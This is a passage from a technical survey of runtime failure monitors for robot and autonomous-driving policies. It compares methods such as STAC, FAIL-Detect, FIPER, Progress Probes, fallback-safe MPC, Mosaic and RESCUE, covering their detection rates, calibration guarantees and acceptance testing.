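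All 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 each. If the guarantee had held, at most about 7 runs should have raised any. Han and Qu then replayed the p-values through e-detectors, which start a new e-process at every step, add up these e-processes and guarantee a minimum mean time to a false alarm. The e-detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000.

The exchangeability assumption failed. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so successive errors shared 95 of them. The correcting program also adjusted to earlier errors, which affected later ones. Two control experiments show that changes in the data can't explain all the alarms, though some may have been justified because real weather and traffic do change. The same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent random scores, but in all 60 runs when Han and Qu tested the complete system on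 artificial data without any change. They didn't establish which part of the system was responsible.

A conformal martingale on a car's successive costs would probably fail in the same way. Using one score per drive makes exchangeability more plausible, but then the monitor gets new evidence only once per drive. The method of Kurečka and colleagues doesn't assume exchangeability, because each of its bets has to be fair given the past. But it needs a set of models broad enough to cover the variation in ordinary traffic, and a broader set makes real changes harder to detect.

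Han and Qu recommend that anyone claiming an anytime-valid guarantee for a deployed monitor also publish the number of alarms on clean data, the results of testing the actual implementation on data with no change over the full length of use, and measurements of how strongly the scores depend on one another. For a driving monitor, the test could be a few hundred simulated drives in ordinary traffic, with the planner and the fallback connected.

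The paper also recommends evaluating the components that have a statistical guarantee separately from those that don't, because in its system the harm came from the response to the alarms. Each alarm made the correcting program adapt faster and partly reset it. During a brief disturbance in the weather data, the alarm went off every 5 to 10 steps, and with one forecasting model the peak error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. A simpler rule that limited the influence of isolated large errors gave most of the benefit without needing a statistical guarantee.

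## Monitoring planners that generate actions without an explicit cost

Cost ranking needs a cost function and a set of predicted futures to apply it to. Many robot arms now run on learned policies that have neither. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them in several passes into an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions such as hand positions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs action chunks, but is a much larger network and takes a written instruction along with the camera images. Both usually learn by imitating human demonstrations, so nobody has to write a cost function. A person can label a run as a success or a failure after it ends, which is too late for a monitor.

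A policy that generates actions without an explicit cost still has a distribution to sample from, because different random numbers give different action chunks. These samples contain no information about the outcomes of the actions. If half the chunks pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, they differ greatly but may all succeed, so a wide spread alone isn't a warning. Monitors for these policies replace the predicted cost distribution with the chunks from the previous decision, the scores of earlier successful runs, futures from a learned dynamics model, or an estimate of how much of the task remains.

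### STAC and Sentinel

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) proposed a monitor called STAC ("statistical measures of temporal action consistency"). They hypothesized that a policy produces similar plans from one decision to the next in familiar situations, but often produces conflicting ones when it is about to fail.

1. At step t, the monitor samples a batch of action chunks, each h actions long. The robot carries out the first k actions of one chunk.
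2. At step t + k, the monitor samples a new batch. The old and new chunks both cover the h − k steps from t + k to t + h − 1.
3. It measures the distance between the two batches over those shared steps, for example with the maximum mean discrepancy that Guo and Su used for prediction errors.
4. It adds the distance to a running total.
5. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which the engineer sets so that only a small fraction of successful calibration runs end above it.

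If each chunk has 16 actions and the robot carries out 8 of them before replanning, successive batches of chunks overlap by 8 steps. Two single chunks may pass an obstacle on different sides by chance, so comparing them could raise a false alarm. Comparing whole batches avoids this because batches with the same mix of routes are close together. A running total of these distances detects slight jitter that would look acceptable at any single decision.

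In a simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Across both conditions, STAC detected 99% of the failed runs and raised an alarm in 6% of the successful ones. Three monitors that measured how unfamiliar the camera images were flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. A simpler score based on the diffusion policy's training error did almost as well as STAC on this task, with 100% detection and 9% false alarms. STAC's advantage was clearer on PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can approach it from several directions. STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90% on that task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one.

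STAC misses a policy that is consistently wrong. If the robot consistently places an object in the wrong spot, or stalls and keeps producing the same output, successive batches agree and the total hardly grows. Agia and colleagues therefore combined STAC with a second monitor in a system called Sentinel. The second monitor sends the video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, along with a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model classifies the run as on course or failing. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one. When given a single image instead of the video, the model classified every successful box-closing run as failing.

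When Agia and colleagues changed the conditions in ways that mainly caused consistent failures, STAC detected only 44% of them. Sentinel detected 93%, while the false-positive rate rose by 7%. They also tested ten failed and ten successful runs of a real chair-pushing robot. STAC detected eight failures, the vision-language model nine, and Sentinel all ten, with one false alarm. These counts are too small to rank the three, but they fit the idea that STAC and the vision-language model miss different failures.

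### FAIL-Detect's time-varying threshold

STAC's total can only grow, and failed runs usually last longest because they continue until the time limit. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, measured how much this delays the alarm. In a simulated task where a robot arm puts a square nut on a rod, successful runs took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. STAC's alarms came after 352 steps on average. A timer set to 211 steps, three standard deviations above the average for successful runs, would have caught any failed run that lasted that long, 141 steps before STAC's average alarm.

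FAIL-Detect calculates a score at each decision and compares it with a threshold that changes over the run. Of the several scores tested, logpZO did best overall. It measures how unfamiliar the robot's current observation is, using a network that learns from successful demonstrations to turn observations into random noise that follows a bell curve. The output for a familiar observation looks like ordinary noise, while the output for an unfamiliar one tends to lie far from zero, so the score is the output's squared length.

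A constant threshold suits such scores badly, because they may normally rise when the gripper closes and fall afterwards. FAIL-Detect instead sets the threshold at step t to

μₜ + h·sₜ,

where μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that step and sₜ measures how much their scores normally vary there. Both come from one group of successful runs. For each run in a second group, the engineer finds the largest value of (score − μₜ)/sₜ over the whole run, and sets h to the 95% quantile of these largest values. (The paper's appendix prints this difference with the opposite sign, which would measure how far scores fall below the average.) Since each run contributes only its largest value, h accounts for every step at once, just as the highest score per episode did in conformal calibration. Xu and colleagues also gave STAC a threshold of this kind. In the nut task its alarms then came after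 119 steps on average, although its accuracy fell in three of the eight simulated settings.

The simulated tasks were the square nut, moving a can, assembling a tool rack, and passing a hammer between two arms. Xu and colleagues repeated each one with the camera bumped 10 centimetres upwards during the run. On real robots, two arms folded a towel or wiped up a spill. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, so the rates of missed failures and false alarms added up to about 48% and 52%. These figures are optimistic because Xu and colleagues picked the best score for each setting after seeing the results. logpZO was among the three most accurate scores in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. It took about 0.04 seconds per decision, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which sampled 256 chunks.

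False alarms were the main problem on the real robots. When the towel started crumpled or had a new colour, most scores became less accurate with a threshold set on normal runs, and at times nearly every successful run set off an alarm. Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs in those conditions were often slow and jerky and might deserve an alarm. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions reduced the false alarms, but an engineer who could collect those runs would already know that the conditions had changed.

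### FIPER: unfamiliar input and scattered actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the sampled actions are also scattered. For example, if a policy handles an unfamiliar towel well, only the first condition should be met, so FIPER should not raise an alarm.

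FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed, on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs tend to differ more on observations unlike those, so the size of the difference is the score. Both networks take as input the policy's embedding of the scene, which is the list of numbers the policy computes from its camera images. Using the embedding makes the score less sensitive to visual details that the policy ignores.

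The second score is the entropy of the sampled action chunks. For each future step, FIPER divides the possible hand positions into bins, counts the samples in each, and calculates −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples in bin i. It then sums the results over the chunk. At a single step, samples split evenly between two bins give an entropy of 0.69, however far apart the bins are, while samples spread evenly over 20 bins give 3.0. A clear choice between two routes therefore scores low, although its variance may be large. STAC can misclassify such a choice, because the old batch contains both routes and the new one contains only the route the robot took.

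FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent decisions, so a brief disturbance rarely triggers an alarm. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and PushT) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The table shows average results for different ways of combining the scores and setting the threshold. The last column gives the average alarm time as a share of the maximum run length.

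| Alarm when | Threshold | Failed runs detected | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Varies, set for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Varies, set separately for each step | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Varies, set separately for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

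Römer and colleagues emphasise the 92% detection rate, which comes with false alarms in about a third of successful runs. The whole-run threshold has the same balanced accuracy, 78%, but its alarms come later. STAC reached 68% and logpZO 69% in the same tests. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type to work best on these five tasks.

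STAC's balanced accuracy on PushT was only 71% in Römer and colleagues' evaluation, compared with more than 90% in the original paper, even though they used test data from that paper. Part of the difference probably comes from replacing the running total with a sliding window. They found that totals over the whole run can be more accurate but detect failures much later, mostly because failed runs last longer. Totals are therefore good enough for sorting finished runs into successes and failures, but a robot that has to stop before it drops something needs the earlier alarm.

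### Scoring futures from a learned model

A monitor can get closer to comparing costs by learning the missing parts. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) trains a dynamics model that predicts the next scene embedding from the current one and the robot's action. The policy takes the same embeddings as input, so the monitor can simulate a run by alternating between policy and model, without generating images.

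At each decision, the monitor samples 200 futures of 10 steps. It first checks how familiar they are by averaging the distance from each predicted embedding to the nearest embedding from a human demonstration. If that average is small enough, a failure classifier scores each future, and the monitor averages the scores. It requests human help when the average score has exceeded 0.6 at five of the last ten steps.

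The classifier serves as a cost function. Liu and colleagues trained it without needing the robot to fail, using the moments just before a human supervisor took over as examples of danger. Its score therefore predicts when that supervisor would intervene. One person supervised each task, and another might have intervened at different moments.

This monitor raises an alarm when the predicted futures look bad, without comparing predictions with what happened. Cost ranking does make that comparison, so it raises no alarm when the predicted costs are already high. But this monitor depends on the dynamics model being right, so the familiarity check comes first.

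Liu and colleagues compared the steps the monitor flagged with those a human supervisor considered unsafe, in two simulated and two real assembly and packing tasks. They divided the number of steps both flagged by the number at least one flagged. The result ranged from 0.21 to 0.32, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for three earlier methods. If the monitor and supervisor each flagged 100 steps, a value of 0.32 would mean they agreed on about 48. The monitor often flagged the right part of the run, but its timing was imprecise.

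Newer policies can include their own predictive model. The policy in *GreenWAM* (2026) generates a video of what should happen along with each action chunk, so a monitor can compare the predicted images with the camera images after the robot has acted. In successful runs in familiar scenes, the mean squared error of the predictions was typically about one ninth of the error from repeating the last image. In a failed run in an unfamiliar scene, the predicted video drifted away from the real one. In another failed run, in a familiar scene, the model correctly predicted that the robot would leave the blocks in the wrong order. The prediction error stayed low, so a monitor based on it would have missed the failure. Detecting such a failure requires evaluating whether the predicted outcome is good, which a cost function or Liu and colleagues' classifier can do.

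*JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a version of the same comparison that needs less computation. The policy learns to predict an embedding of the future scene during training, so checking the prediction takes one extra pass through the image encoder and no additional model. *ReAP* (2026) takes the other approach, predicting the risk of failure from the robot's intended actions. Such predictions can be wrong when the actions are unusual. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) gives an example of a world model that, given unfamiliar actions, predicted that a robot arm would pass through a table, so a monitor relying on that prediction would not flag a collision.

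### Progress Probes

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) estimate progress from a VLA's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while it chooses an action. They record the activations z of π0.5, an openly available VLA, on successful demonstrations. They fit a linear formula, w·z + b, to predict the fraction of the run that remains, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. No one has to label the data by hand, because the fraction can be computed from the length of each demonstration.

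At runtime, the monitor compares this estimate with the fraction that would remain in a successful run of average length μ:

score at step t = (estimated fraction remaining) − (1 − t/μ).

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the activations indicate that 60% remains, the difference, 0.35, is the score. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. This can catch a robot that is stuck, even if its actions are consistent.

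The score also rises with elapsed time. At step 300 the expected fraction is −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the method estimates that the task is finished. Any run that goes on long enough will therefore trigger an alarm. Some of the method's accuracy on whole runs may come from failed runs being longer, and the paper doesn't include a baseline that uses only elapsed time, which would show how much.

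Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the monitor with earlier ones on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, where half the runs failed. The comparison includes two methods that also learn from failed runs: SAFE, a failure classifier that uses the VLA's activations, and Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones by their highest scores. For the last column, they trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three.

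| Monitor | Learns from failed runs | Same tasks as in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (simpler version) | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | Not tested |
| Progress Probes | No | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| FAIL-Detect's logpZO | No | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FIPER's unfamiliarity score | No | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER's entropy score | No | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| STAC | No | 0.477 | 0.482 |

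On the tasks used in training, Progress Probes did about as well as the best alternatives. Its advantage was on new tasks, where the scores based on unfamiliarity did badly because everything was unfamiliar. FIPER's entropy score also worked on new tasks, since it depends on how scattered the actions are, whatever the task. The comparison tested FIPER's two scores separately, so it doesn't show how well the combined alarm works. STAC did no better than chance, perhaps because π0.5 tends to fail consistently, which STAC can't detect.

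Progress Probes performed less well as an alarm. With thresholds that flagged 5% of successful runs, it detected 64% of failures by the end of the run, while the two versions of SAFE detected 77% and 72%. On average, its alarms came 60% of the way through the episode. Computing the score took 0.026 milliseconds, about 1/20,000 of the time Robometer took.

The results on a real arm are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested 20 runs of each of six tasks and measured how well the score separated the steps before and after a failure. They give an average AUROC of 0.78 for Progress Probes and 0.69 for logpZO, but their figures for the individual tasks average 0.72 and 0.76, which would put logpZO ahead. One task, pouring coffee beans without spilling any, accounts for much of the discrepancy. Progress Probes scored 0.26 on it, far worse than chance, but 0.84 when that task was left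 out of its training. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much, but this wouldn't explain why training on the task made the result worse. Showing that Progress Probes beats logpZO on real robots would take more runs and a check of these averages.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) is designed to monitor VLAs fine-tuned on particular tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also uses internal activations, both to predict failures and to identify their type.

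### Which monitors have a statistical guarantee

STAC, FAIL-Detect and FIPER's whole-run threshold have a conformal guarantee that limits false alarms over a whole successful run, under the usual exchangeability assumption. The same limit applies to FIPER's combined alarm because it sounds only if each score has exceeded its own threshold.

None of the three bounds the share of missed failures, because the engineer calibrates them without failed runs. The guarantee also excludes successful runs in new conditions. FIPER's whole-run threshold flagged 16% of successful runs, above the 5.5% average of the limits that Römer and colleagues chose. This is consistent with the guarantee because the tests included successful runs with changed objects and positions. An engineer who expects the robot to meet new objects should expect the higher rate.

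Small calibration sets weaken the guarantee further. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs, but Agia and colleagues had ten for the real chair task, so the lowest limit they could support was 9.1%. Xu and colleagues had fewer than 19 runs in the group that determines h in five of the eight calibrations on real robots. Römer and colleagues trained FIPER's unfamiliarity score on the same runs they used for calibration, and they acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

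FIPER's step-by-step threshold, which had the 92% detection rate, does not guarantee a limit on false alarms over a whole run, because they accumulate from one decision to the next. Sentinel as a whole has no such guarantee either, because nothing limits the false alarms of its vision-language model.

Liu and colleagues chose their thresholds without a guarantee, and Bhardwaj and colleagues state none for Progress Probes. An engineer could add a guarantee to either monitor with conformal calibration on the policy's own successful runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead set their threshold on held-out demonstrations. A policy may be slower than its demonstrator even when it succeeds, so this threshold could flag many successful runs.

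## Testing a monitor and its response before relying on it

Calibration on normal runs doesn't show whether the monitor detects failures early enough, so an engineer has to test that. The tests should also cover the response, because an alarm helps only if whatever takes over does better than the planner would have.

### An acceptance procedure

1. Before computing any scores, write down what counts as a failure, how long a run lasts and which alarms count as correct.
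2. Count the alarms on fresh normal runs, using the same software that the robot will use in operation.
3. Introduce shifts of increasing severity, each starting at a random time.
4. For each severity, report the share of failures detected, the delay, and the time left to act when the alarm sounded.
5. Connect the fallback, repeat the tests and compare the outcomes with those of the planner alone.

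The definition of failure can decide the result of a test. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors for VLAs on simulated robot arms. All 262 failed runs in its data ended at a time limit of 220 steps, while successful runs typically took about 100. A score that only counted elapsed steps therefore separated failures from successes perfectly. One real monitor measured the time since the robot's hand last moved by more than a centimetre. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole runs but 0.637 over only an early part of each run. A tester should decide in advance how much of each run to use and include a plain timer among the monitors.

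The second step needs fresh runs because the validation runs were already used to set the threshold. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds that should have flagged 5% of successful runs. On held-out runs with OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA, the hand-movement monitor flagged 7.25%. A failure classifier that used the VLA's internal activations flagged 26.5%, probably in part because its test runs came from new tasks. Testing the complete program also exposes broken assumptions, as it did when all 135 runs on real data streams produced alarms.

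### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the monitor raises no alarm in 59 independent normal runs. If its true false-alarm rate were 5% per run, the chance of seeing no alarms would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. The test shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 5%. With n runs and no alarms, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Showing that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm an hour takes 538 runs of 20 seconds each without an alarm, or about three hours of driving. The runs have to be independent, so they can't all come from a single drive.

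Requiring no alarms rejects many good monitors. A monitor with a true alarm rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of completing 59 runs without an alarm. With 181 runs, the engineer can allow up to four alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 5%, and the same monitor passes about 70% of the time. As in the tests for a shift, the engineer has to choose the number of runs and the permitted number of alarms in advance.

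The same arithmetic applies to missed failures. If a monitor detects all 59 independent failures in a test, the result shows only that it misses fewer than about 5% of failures of that kind.

### Graded shifts and the time left to act

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) tested a monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. Each run began in clear weather. The type of bad weather, its severity and its starting time were random, so a monitor could not do well just by raising an alarm at a fixed time.

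The mildest shifts should leave the robot's performance unchanged, to test whether a cost monitor correctly ignores them. The most severe should cause failures quickly. Cao and colleagues found the limit of their monitor this way. The robot arm most often failed before the alarm was raised when they pushed it with a force of 25 newtons in a drawer task, or rotated its motion commands by 137° or 180° in a bowl task.

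An average delay doesn't show whether there was time to respond. Suppose the hatchback cuts in 10 metres ahead of the car while travelling 5 metres a second slower. Without braking, the car hits it after 2 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared slows the car to the hatchback's speed in 0.6 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 1.6 metres, so the car has to start braking within 1.7 seconds. An alarm after half a second leaves 1.2 seconds to spare, but an alarm after 1.8 seconds comes too late, even though the cars haven't collided yet. A test report should count that late alarm as a miss, along with the failures that set off no alarm.

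### Why a cost monitor may stay silent

A monitor that tracks a planner's cost can miss a hazard that the cost leaves out. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a drone landing on a burning roof and a walking robot passing a person on a ladder. A cost based on distance to obstacles can stay low in both cases. In operation, the gap shows up when people report incidents or take over the controls while the observed cost is ordinary. Engineers can look for such gaps before deployment by listing hazards, staging each one in a simulator and checking that the cost rises.

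If the predicted distribution is too wide, few observed costs look extreme and the monitor raises too few alarms. With 59 sampled futures and an alarm only when the observed cost exceeds all of them, a correct model produces about 17 alarms in 1,000 independent checks. If there are none, the predicted costs are probably too spread out or too high. A plot of the rank p-values helps distinguish the two. The p-values are spread evenly when the model is correct, bunch around the middle when the predictions are too spread out, and bunch near 1 when the predicted costs are too high. The nuPlan result, where the best threshold was the worst 35% of predicted costs, also pointed to a distribution that was too wide.

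**The planner and the monitor share a wrong state estimate.** The taxiing aircraft used a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre line from camera images. In each of 20 example runs, rain made the estimates so inaccurate that the aircraft left the runway. A cost computed from those estimates could have stayed low throughout. A gap between that cost and one computed from an independent source, such as the simulator's true state or a sensor that the planner doesn't use, is a sign of this failure.

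A monitor can have a high detection rate and still prevent nothing if its alarms coincide with the collisions. This problem shows up as alarm times clustered at or after the last moment when the fallback could have worked.

Someone who wants to cause harm may be able to do so gradually by shaping events so that each observed cost stays below the threshold. The limits on false alarms don't protect against this, because they apply only to normal operation. Signs of such interference include a long run of costs in the upper part of the predicted range and unusually many costs just below the threshold. A test that accumulates evidence can detect such a run, and fixed safety limits that don't depend on the predictions provide a second barrier.

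*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that combining specialised detectors can cover some of these gaps. But the engineer then has to measure the alarm rate of the whole combination.

### Keeping a fallback available at every step

Some responses create new dangers. A drone that simply lands when its camera fails may come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore require a fallback to end in a recovery set, a set of safe states in which the robot can remain whatever disturbances occur, using only measurements that don't depend on the failed component. The drone's recovery set includes having landed in an empty field but not on the road.

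Their controller, fallback-safe model predictive control, makes sure that the robot can always get there.

1. At each step, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan from the current state estimate.
2. The fallback plan has to reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every disturbance and every estimation error within stated bounds.
3. Both plans have to begin with the same action, which the robot carries out.
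4. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the stored fallback plan. Otherwise, the controller computes two new plans.

Because the plans share their first action, the stored fallback is still valid one step later. The requirement also changes how the robot behaves when nothing is wrong. In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road. It slowed down, keeping the option of landing on the near side, and did not cross until it had found a plan for landing on the far side. With a controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, the drone crash-landed on the road.

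The method works only if the alarm sounds no later than the first time the estimation error exceeds its bound. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the threshold on runs in which this happens, using the monitor's score at that moment. The chance of a missed fault is then at most

δ + 1/(N + 1) + d,

where δ is the chosen risk, N is the number of calibration runs with a fault, and d is the total variation distance between the conditions at the first fault in calibration and in operation. Limiting the first two terms to a total of 5% takes at least 20 runs with a fault. Normal runs don't count towards this number.

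The aircraft's controller tolerated errors of up to 1.3 metres from the centre line and 7 degrees in heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. With 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The remaining stops were unnecessary, although many may have followed a real perception fault.

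The guarantee assumes that the fallback's measurements (for the aircraft, its speed) stay accurate. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, unlike SODA-MPC, which resumes normal planning when its score drops.

### Mosaic: choosing between two planners

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) keeps an alternative planner running all the time instead of waiting for an alarm. At each step, the learned planner FlowDrive* and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed both propose a path. A shared check rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds if other road users kept the same speed and direction. Mosaic then scores the remaining paths for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best one. If the check rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared.

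The table gives scores out of 100. In the first nuPlan test, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the second they react to the car. interPlan extends nuPlan with 80 unusual or highly interactive scenes.

| Planner | nuPlan, recorded traffic | nuPlan, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive* | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
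| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

The gain was largest on interPlan, where conditions differed most from those the planners were designed for. In ten scenes with crashed cars in the way, each planner scored 0 on its own, while Mosaic scored 29.8. But 54.10 is still a low score, so combining two planners does not make the car competent in unfamiliar scenes.

Mosaic's improvement in safety came mainly from the shared check and the stronger brake. In 1,118 reactive nuPlan scenarios, each original planner had 25 at-fault collisions, while Mosaic had 16 with the check and 40 without it. With the check, PDM-Closed alone had 17 and FlowDrive* alone had 15, so using both planners raised the score without preventing more collisions.

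Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions. They attribute ten to benchmark flaws that no planner could have overcome, and two to the other vehicle. The other four came from perception noise and the assumption that vehicles keep their speed and direction. Both problems affected every version that used the same check, so a second planner could not correct for them.

The two planners' failures were also correlated. The check rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45% of steps, FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%, and both in 0.12%. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed in about 0.0017% of steps, roughly a seventieth of the observed rate. An engineer therefore can't multiply the failure rates of a planner and its backup to estimate how often both fail.

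The results also roughly indicate how much a false alarm would harm performance if the response were to switch off the learned planner. Without the learned planner, PDM-Closed and the shared check had a reactive nuPlan score of 92.37 instead of 94.18, and there was one more collision. Such a mild response allows a higher false-alarm rate than an emergency stop would.

### FORTRESS: preparing a fallback plan in advance

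A fixed response such as "land on the nearest roof" is unsafe if that roof is on fire. Ganai and colleagues' system, FORTRESS, does the slow part of choosing a safer response before any alarm. While the robot operates normally, a vision-language model looks for possible destinations, such as empty flat roofs, and a language model lists types of hazard, such as high temperature or nearby people. FORTRESS then turns text descriptions of places into lists of numbers and measures how close each description is to each type of hazard. It treats a place as dangerous if its description is closer to a hazard than nearly all descriptions from earlier safe operation.

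When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot plans a path to one of the stored destinations that avoids obstacles and the listed hazards. If it can't find a safe path, it tries another destination. On a real drone, finding destinations took 5.8 seconds on average and listing hazards took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, checking for hazards took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers about 13 metres in that time, so it also needs a safe action to take until the plan is ready.

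The hazard check was less reliable on a real robot than on some of the artificial test data. On descriptions from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version identified 82% of the dangerous places and 98% of the safe ones. Two other versions, which differed only in the model that converts text to numbers, identified 59% and 51% of the dangerous places. The best model for one setting was not the best for another, so an engineer has to test the models where the robot will operate.

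FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm in time. Ganai and colleagues note that it currently uses stationary destinations and avoidance zones of fixed size, so it can't yet plan a merge into moving traffic. It is also designed to prevent failures and doesn't plan recovery from one already under way.

### RESCUE: whether acting on the alarm helps

To find out whether an alarm is worth acting on, a tester needs to know what would have happened with each response, which is possible in a simulator. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, for 1,562 episodes and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They later restored these states and ran 128,340 alternative continuations, or branches. In some branches, the policy carried on. In others, the arm paused, in some cases lowered and released what it was holding,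 and then drew back before the policy resumed.

A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. In the main OpenVLA-OFT test, 66 of 481 runs failed. Only 14 of the failed runs contained a state that was recoverable by carrying on, and the last such state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. The recovery script raised the number to 33 and the median to step 64. In 32 of the failed runs, neither response reached the 50% threshold at any saved state.

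The same script did harm with two deliberately weakened versions of the policy. It reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 out of 51 with one version, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 with the other. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the response that follows it.

If the policy simply carried on, each monitor's alarm came after the last recoverable state in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a recoverable state. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, the chance to recover often ended so early that an alarm at a random step would have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures. Late alarms alone therefore don't show that the monitors were badly timed.

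A simpler response is to stop the robot, reset the task and try again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. Stopping then costs less than never intervening if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × dS/L,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures detected, S is the running time saved for each detected failure, and L is the extra cost of a false alarm.

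In the main OpenVLA-OFT test, the hand-movement monitor detected 87.9% of failures, at step 133 on average. Stopping a failing run then, instead of at step 220, saved about 0.09 resets. A false alarm added 1.24 resets, because it interrupted a run that would have succeeded and forced a new attempt. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures. With 13.7% of runs failing, the break-even false-alarm rate f* was 1.0%, but the monitor flagged 7.25% of successful runs. Using the monitor took 0.084 more resets per completed task than never intervening (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139). Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate below about 2% to 3% to reduce resets in the main tests of the two VLAs.

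The usual measures of a monitor can favour it even when acting on its alarms doesn't reliably help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. Of the 75 results, 61 favoured the monitor, though the results overlap and so aren't independent tests. Stopping and resetting didn't reliably lead to a lower loss than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. A rule that stopped every unfinished OpenVLA-OFT run at step 168 did better than the hand-movement monitor, with a loss only 0.004 resets higher than that of never intervening.

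Responding with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still showed no clear benefit in the main tests. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on held-out runs. Monitoring was more useful when failures were common. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, the classifier based on internal activations saved up to 0.043 resets per task.

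These results come from simulated failures that wasted time but damaged nothing. Including even a fairly small amount of damage in the formula changes the conclusion. If each detected failure would otherwise have caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, the hand-movement monitor would break even at its actual false-alarm rate. For a car, preventing a collision is worth far more than the time lost to an unnecessary slowdown, but a false alarm that triggers hard braking can cause a collision. An engineer has to quantify both the benefit of preventing failures and the harm from false alarms before choosing a threshold, particularly since most alarms are false when failures are rare.

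A tester who uses restored states also has to check the replays. In this study, all 3,000 replays reproduced the original movements exactly, but a stricter test without random disturbances showed that some branches were giving the policy the wrong camera noise. The researchers had to rerun those branches.

### Monitors in a safety case

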